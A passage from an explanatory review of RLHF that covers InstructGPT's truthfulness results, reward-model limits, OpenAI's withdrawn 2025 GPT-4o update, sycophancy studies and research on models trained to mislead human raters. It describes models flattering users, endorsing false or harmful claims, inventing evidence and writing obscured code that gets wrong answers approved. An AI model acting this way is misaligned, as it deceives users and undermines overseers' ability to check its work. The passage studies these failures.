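| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
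| | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The model trained with the pretraining term surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On DROP without examples in the prompt, adding the term recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost with PPO.

The gains in harmlessness were narrower. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Labelers had often rewarded the models for doing what the user asked, and the researchers suggest that this may be the models' greatest limitation. The researchers also let the models write dishonest answers on request.

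### Was it twice as truthful?

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness about the wider world with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests whether models repeat popular myths. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and politics, and some people answer them falsely because of a misconception. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. Because the largest models generally did worst, they concluded that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising remedy than making models bigger, an idea that InstructGPT offered an early chance to test.

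Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the gains "small but significant" and report that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT does slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The two descriptions seem to rest on different graders. An automatic grader, itself a fine-tuned GPT-3, scored the answers as follows when the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers:

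| Size (weights) | GPT-3: truthful and informative | InstructGPT: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 19% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 25% | 69% |

The average over the three sizes rises from 21% to 48%, which could explain a phrase like "about twice as often". The results section relies on human ratings instead. In 2022 Evans, Lin and Hilton had people rate a random sample of InstructGPT's answers, and found lower scores than the automatic scores OpenAI had published in January. Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The "twice" in the introduction is probably left over from those scores, and "small but significant" is the better summary.

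The automatic grader had matched human ratings about 90% of the time on families of models it had not been trained on, but it misjudged InstructGPT's answers. InstructGPT wrote in a new style, with long answers full of caveats, and in the grader's training data caveats had tended to accompany true answers. Evans and colleagues write that a typical answer says it is difficult to know whether something is true because it depends on several factors. That answer is false if the factors don't make the question hard. Nobody had trained InstructGPT against this grader, and the style that led to the grader's errors came from training the model to please labelers.

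TruthfulQA can also reward models for declining to answer. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the test has a second score for answers that are both truthful and informative. When models were instructed to say "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the automatic grader rated the answers of the 6-billion-weight model trained with PPO alone as truthful on 93% of questions, but as both truthful and informative on only 19%.

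### The measurement OpenAI could not make

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a helpful, honest and harmless model, but they said they could not test its honesty: "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs". Instead, they measured TruthfulQA scores and how often the model made up information in closed-domain tasks. They said these measures capture only a small part even of truthfulness.

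TruthfulQA cannot distinguish model A in the first section, which believes its true answer, from model B, which gives the same answer without believing it. Similarly, if a summary includes a figure that isn't in the article, the labeler ticks the box for invented content whether the model misread the article or added the figure because summaries with figures look better. The results are therefore good evidence that InstructGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but they are not evidence about whether it was more honest.

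Labelers put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in testing, which also makes the results harder to interpret. InstructGPT won under criteria somewhat different from those its reward model had learned, which makes the 85% more impressive. But nobody trained a version with truthfulness first, so the results don't show how much less truthful the model was because training put helpfulness first. Even in the final evaluation, labelers were supposed to prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice.

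### Socks and a cannonball

Ouyang and colleagues published some of InstructGPT's failures on prompts they chose to illustrate particular faults. One prompt asks why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3's answer is nonsense about tasting enlightenment. InstructGPT's answer is fluent and much more misleading. It begins with a disclaimer that there is no clear answer, followed by a claim that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It ends with the caveats that no hard scientific evidence supports these theories and that the importance of eating socks is up to the individual.

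The answer is full of hedges, but it never questions whether anyone should eat socks, and the experts it cites are made up. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation covered almost exactly this case. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises for the models to learn to reject them.

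The other prompt is a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very likely explode, but InstructGPT replies that there is no way to predict the result accurately. It lists factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material, and offers outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that labelers may have rewarded hedging as a result and that the reward model may have learned to do the same.

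Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose labelers prefer a hedged answer 80% of the time on open questions and 40% of the time on settled ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A reward model that can't tell them apart is trained on data in which hedged answers win 60% of the comparisons. It minimises its loss by adding about 0.4 to the reward for hedged answers on every question, including those about pumpkins. At OpenAI's setting of $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy would turn that bonus into a more than 600-million-fold increase in the relative probability of hedging. The policy would therefore hedge even on settled questions, where the labelers usually preferred unhedged answers.

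*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as a general weakness of reward models, which often learn features that correlate with people's approval instead of the features that cause it. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could greatly reduce both failures by having labelers find prompts that the model handles badly and adding them to the training data. That seems plausible for false premises, which a labeler can spot. Hedging is harder to reduce this way, because on less obvious questions labelers can't tell whether the model is really uncertain.

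### Whose preferences?

About 40 people produced the judgements that shaped InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened applicants with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. Only 19 answered an anonymous survey, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

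Two of these labelers, judging the same answers, agreed 72.6% of the time. To check whether the models had just learned one team's particular preferences, the researchers hired a second group who produced no training data and took no screening test. This group agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The drop of under three points suggests that the reward models learned mostly shared preferences, though only among people hired through the same two companies for the same job.

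The 73% agreement rate could arise in two quite different ways. Labelers might broadly agree but occasionally slip, each picking the majority's favourite about 84% of the time (since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$). Or they might be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest (since $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 0.73$). In the first case, a perfect reward model would predict individual choices 84% of the time, so the actual model, at 72.4%, could still improve considerably. In the second, no model could exceed 73%, and the remaining errors would reflect real disagreement that more data won't resolve. OpenAI collected only one judgement on most comparisons, so its training data mostly can't show which ones were contested.

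Researchers and customers influenced the model too. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases, and customers wrote most of the prompts. OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees' contacts. A customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform as long as possible.

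In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) build a broader critique on facts like these. They call it sociotechnical because it covers both the model and the institutions and working conditions around it. They argue that labelers who depend on the work for income will give the ratings they think a mostly Western employer wants. A model trained on those ratings, they say, then applies one group's values, fixed at one moment, to everyone else. Users rarely learn who the labelers were. They also object that developers leave "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" vague and then report progress on them.

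The point about incentives applies directly to InstructGPT, since OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper, among others, for their charge of vagueness, but the charge is weaker here because OpenAI gave its labelers written definitions with examples. OpenAI's experience supports their doubts about judging harm out of context. Early in the project, labelers marked whether answers were potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

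Researchers using probes have found some information about truth in models' activations, and they can test whether a model's stated confidence draws on that information. It is therefore premature to say, as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also do, that a model cannot honestly express uncertainty because it has no capacity for introspection.

Ouyang and colleagues had conceded much of this critique in advance. They claimed to have aligned a model with a specific group of people for a specific application, and said they were not claiming that their labelers, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. They wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that can adapt to different groups, or giving some judgements more weight when a text mainly affects a minority. This concession defends the paper better than it defends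 the product, because OpenAI had made InstructGPT models the default for every developer using its service.

### Which problems better feedback can fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the method's known problems by where they arise: in the feedback, in the reward model or in the policy. They also marked each as tractable, meaning that developers could address it and still be doing RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need some other method. They admit that the line between the two is soft. These are some of their main entries:

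| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Labelers are unrepresentative, make careless mistakes or see only part of what matters | People judge difficult work badly, and models can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward cannot represent people who disagree; a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; a policy can exploit its errors |
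| Policy | The policy inherits biases from the base model, loses variety and remains open to attack | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |

Casper and colleagues would class a labeler's belief in the Great Wall myth as a tractable problem. OpenAI could have hired an astronomer, or paid three people to judge each comparison. Errors in judging difficult work are less tractable. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They class disagreement among labelers as a fundamental problem, because a single reward treats it as noise and favors the majority's view. They report agreement rates between 63% and 77% across three projects, including InstructGPT.

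Comparisons also lose information that matters for truth. In one of their examples, option A is always worth 1 to the person judging. Option B is worth 10, but the person notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B's perceived value averages 4. Similarly, a careful correction that most labelers overlook can lose most comparisons to a less valuable answer.

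Developers also cannot rely on labelers to catch these errors afterwards because, as Casper and colleagues point out, when human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in one tend to recur in the other. InstructGPT's 85% comes from this kind of test. The difference between models A and B belongs in the table's last row because it can remain even when the feedback and the reward are correct.

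In later work, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that the list covers the technical side of training but not what happens when people use the resulting model. They add, for example, that a more natural conversational style can mislead users about what kind of thing they are talking to. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. By Casper and colleagues' classification, this is a tractable problem with the feedback, but it is a large one for anyone training a model to be truthful.

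The newer training methods change which entries apply. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that AI feedback costs about a tenth as much as human ranking. The AI judge can still be mistaken, however. Where an answer key exists, as in RLVR, using it removes most of the problems in the first row. The last row still applies, because a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is always correct.

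## The 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered its users

When ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, they are rating answers to their own questions, whereas InstructGPT's labelers mostly rated answers to other people's. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these user ratings. The company withdrew the update a few days later because the model flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when accuracy or sound judgement calls for disagreement.

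OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the week after the release, described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported the more worrying problem that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What OpenAI changed

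OpenAI's post-training still began with supervised fine-tuning, but by 2025 the reward in reinforcement learning combined many signals. They covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

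OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weighting might be enough to favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 less than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.4 more on the click reward, and that the total reward is the primary reward plus $w$ times the click reward. The flattering answer's total is then 0.1 lower than the frank one's when $w = 1$ and 0.1 higher when $w = 1.5$. At InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the flattering answer's probability relative to the frank one would fall by a factor of 148 under the ideal policy in the first case and rise by the same factor in the second.

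Neither post gives the real weights or reports a run without the click reward, so it is hard to say how much the clicks contributed. The posts also differ slightly on whether using clicks was new. In April, OpenAI presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In May, it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on that data. OpenAI may have used the clicks less directly before the update.

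### What the tests showed before release

Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the new model and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each candidate model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec discourages it.

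OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It went with the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same data OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks was likely to pass. Casper and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap in 2023.

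The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the promised changes concern testing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, let some users try new models early and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test results look good. These measures give staff grounds to stop a bad model but don't change the incentive that produced it. In its April post, OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in training. That might help when people come to regret advice they liked, but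 it would help less when they never discover that a pleasing answer was false.

### Feedback from users and from labelers

Suppose a woman writing a tourist brochure asks ChatGPT to confirm that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. An informed labeler with written instructions about truthfulness will mark down a reply that confirms it. The woman may well give that reply a thumbs-up, because she believes the myth, wants to keep her opening paragraph, and hasn't been asked to check facts. OpenAI could screen and instruct 40 labelers, but not the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week, and it received ratings only from those who chose to give them.

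User feedback carries information that labelers lack, such as whether the code ran or whether the advice addressed the actual problem. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, especially when people ask about their own lives, which the company said it had seen less of a year earlier.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give two reasons in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why a rater might reward agreement. The rater may find an agreeable reply kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches it. The second reason applies most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent labelers. If they are right, training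 on thumbs-up clicks is especially likely to produce sycophancy, because users are rating replies to their own prompts.

Paid raters can favour agreement too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user claimed to be unsure.

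To look for a cause, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a logistic regression predicted the crowdworker's choice from those features. Its predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

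During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

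Newer data weaken the idea that raters simply like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was not. They graded replies from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then subtracted how often the chosen reply was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one:

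| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and often largest where the user's claim is valid and agreement is appropriate. The last column fits the conjecture about people who judge replies to their own prompts, because real users rewarded agreement with false moral claims far more than the other two groups did. The overall figures fit it less well because HH-RLHF has the larger gap. The datasets contain different questions and answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

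Training can still amplify a modest preference, as it may have done with InstructGPT's hedging. In HH-RLHF, when one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time. If a reward model gave agreement the corresponding bonus of 0.35 on every question, the ideal policy at InstructGPT's settings would multiply the odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing by about 50 million. A good reward model would learn to apply the bonus only where the user is right, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a model learns to reward agreement in general.

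Raters' working conditions could also bias their choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that tired or distressed raters may come to prefer different replies, such as more emotionally validating ones. The effect would average out over many judgements if it varied at random from rater to rater, but raters who share an employer and a stressful workload might shift in the same direction. The researchers propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking.

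### When training increases agreement

Sharma and colleagues' mixed results leave open when optimising for a reward makes a model more sycophantic and when it makes the model less so. Shapira and colleagues answer this for the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by an exponential of the reward. They use $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient in InstructGPT's objective. In the formulas here, $\beta$ is still the coefficient itself, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

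Take a prompt $x$ that expresses a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, and write $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for the exponential weight. The normalising number $Z(x)$ is the average of $w$ over the reference model's answers, so the ideal policy endorses the belief with probability $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,w]/Z(x)$. Subtracting the reference model's own probability of doing so gives

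$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, w)}{Z(x)}$$

Because $Z(x)$ is always positive, sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exponential weight than the rest of the reference model's answers.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns the same reward, and that reward is higher by $\Delta$ than the reward for every correction. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the ideal policy agrees with probability

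$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With a reward advantage of 1, this gives:

| Reference model agrees | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 73% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 1% of the time | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident in its own knowledge, and so rarely agrees with the mistake, is effectively safe from amplification. The second row supports this conclusion when optimisation is weak, but not at $\beta = 0.1$, and InstructGPT used a still smaller $\beta$. Real training falls short of the ideal policy, but an answer that comes up once in a hundred attempts is common enough for a long training run to sample and reinforce.

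Rewards usually vary within each group of answers, so the group with the higher average reward does not always become more common. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time, for an average of 0.5. With very weak optimisation ($\beta = 5$), agreement rises from 50% to 51%. At $\beta = 1$, it falls to 15%, because the weights are exponential and the few excellent corrections dominate. Agreement can likewise increase despite a lower average reward if the model occasionally produces a compliment that scores very highly.

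When optimisation is weak, only the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections matters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this difference equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. Its average log-odds are −0.09, however, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly less common.

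Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions to which Sharma and colleagues had added a user's doubtful suggestion or challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models that had between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion weights. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

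That figure is approximate. The instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their content, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone highly whatever the answer says. Some prompts also contained no false belief. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and it would be odd to call agreement a failure.

The test of the theory's main prediction is more convincing. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement, sampled answers from a different model, and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that a public model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

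### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer could subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ideal RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with the user's false belief no more often than the reference model does. They proved that there is exactly one, and that ordinary RLHF would produce it with the corrected reward

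$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average exponential weights of the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the simple case above, $m_1 = e^{1/\beta}$ and $m_0 = 1$, so the penalty is 1. It cancels the reward advantage and returns agreement to 50%. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would cost too much to compute, they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

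They did not train a model with this correction. It needs a detector, perhaps another language model or a linear probe, to identify when a prompt contains a false belief and when an answer endorses it. A developer who can recognise every false belief has solved much of the problem, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already made the reference model sycophantic, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest they can, the corrected policy will remain so.

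Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human raters with explicit rules or AI judges, which might avoid inheriting raters' biases. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

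They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge applying either these rubrics or rubrics for the opposite qualities. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the desirable qualities wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained for the opposite qualities. Wrong agreement was more common with the desirable version of all 20 qualities. But the difference was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen qualities likely to cause trouble. When they used 20 randomly chosen qualities, training for the desirable version increased wrong agreement for some and reduced it for others.

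### How flattery affects people

Most early tests of sycophancy used questions with known answers. But a model can also flatter people without saying anything false, such as when they ask whether they were right to walk out on a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, studied such cases.

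The study tested 11 models on three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases on average, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

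In the headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' average was 48 higher, which would put it at about 87%. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design because the researchers kept only posts that the forum had condemned.

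The rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which excludes most replies. For a typical model, only about 1,430 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts counted, so the 47% rate means the model explicitly endorsed roughly one act in ten. The researchers report that the overall finding also holds under broader definitions that include implicit approval.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers had set the model either to affirm people about as often as commercial models do, or to push back.

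Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

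People still preferred the affirming answers. They rated the quality of these answers 9–15% higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". A company that trains on ratings like these, or uses them to choose between models, will tend to favour the flattering model, even though it leaves people less willing to apologise.

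The experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from flattery. They compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results could also mean that criticism makes people more willing to apologise.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also published the widest recent comparison, in October 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a model and recorded in advance whether each user's claim deserved agreement. An AI grader marked when a model validated a claim it should have challenged. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

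Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. On average, models gave in 34.2% of the time to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% of the time to users who seemed open to it. The users who seemed unwilling are the ones who most need a frank answer, but they are probably the least likely to give it a thumbs-up.

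On this test, some models are very rarely sycophantic, while others still agree wrongly almost half the time. It is unclear whether sycophancy has fallen overall since 2025, because the study did not track changes over time and its questions and grading differ from those in *Science*, so the rates are not comparable. The most recent models it tested, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' newest.

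The same study is also relevant to memory, one of the features in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. OpenAI had said that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were evidently responding to information about the user. The profiles were synthetic and more detailed than what a chatbot may remember about a real person, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

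## A study of misled human raters and its failed replication

Nobody asked the people who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up to check its answers. Raters whose only task is to judge whether an answer is correct, and who earn more for judging well, should be harder to fool with a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to fool such raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), and concluded that it does. In 2026, three other researchers found faults in the training set-up that put much of that conclusion in doubt.

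### Correctness, judgement and proxy

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. $R^*$ measures what the developer really wants, which in their experiments is a correct answer. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the signal used in training, an automatic stand-in for that verdict, such as a reward model. RLHF raises $R^{\text{train}}$, and the developer hopes the other two will rise with it.

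They can diverge in two places. If a policy learns to produce some odd string of text that the reward model scores highly, $R^{\text{train}}$ rises alone, and anyone who reads the output will reject it. But if the policy learns to make "yes, you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" more convincing by inventing a quotation from an astronaut, $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ may both rise while the answer stays wrong. A developer who checks the model by asking people would see only an improvement. Wen and colleagues call this second case "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from earlier experiments in which researchers prompted or trained a model to mislead.

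### The experiment

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

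The researchers used models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and trained them with PPO after supervised fine-tuning. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

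Thirty-five experienced readers and ten engineering and computing students then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per dataset. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
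|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training. If about half the answers were right throughout, it follows from that row that raters also accepted *correct* answers about 10 points less often after training. Persuasion alone would not cause that drop, so training may also have made the arguments harder to judge.

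RLHF had changed the outputs, but the raters had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds against 540). The models that answered reading questions invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the inventions were more relevant and the arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. The programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed every test the rater wrote. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

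As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on $R^*$, using the answer key or the full set of tests. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters were misled much less often than after training on $R^{\text{train}}$. This is consistent with a flawed reward causing models to mislead raters. The researchers also took it as a sign that their RLHF code worked, but the control bypassed the reward model, so it couldn't have revealed a fault in the reward model's inputs.

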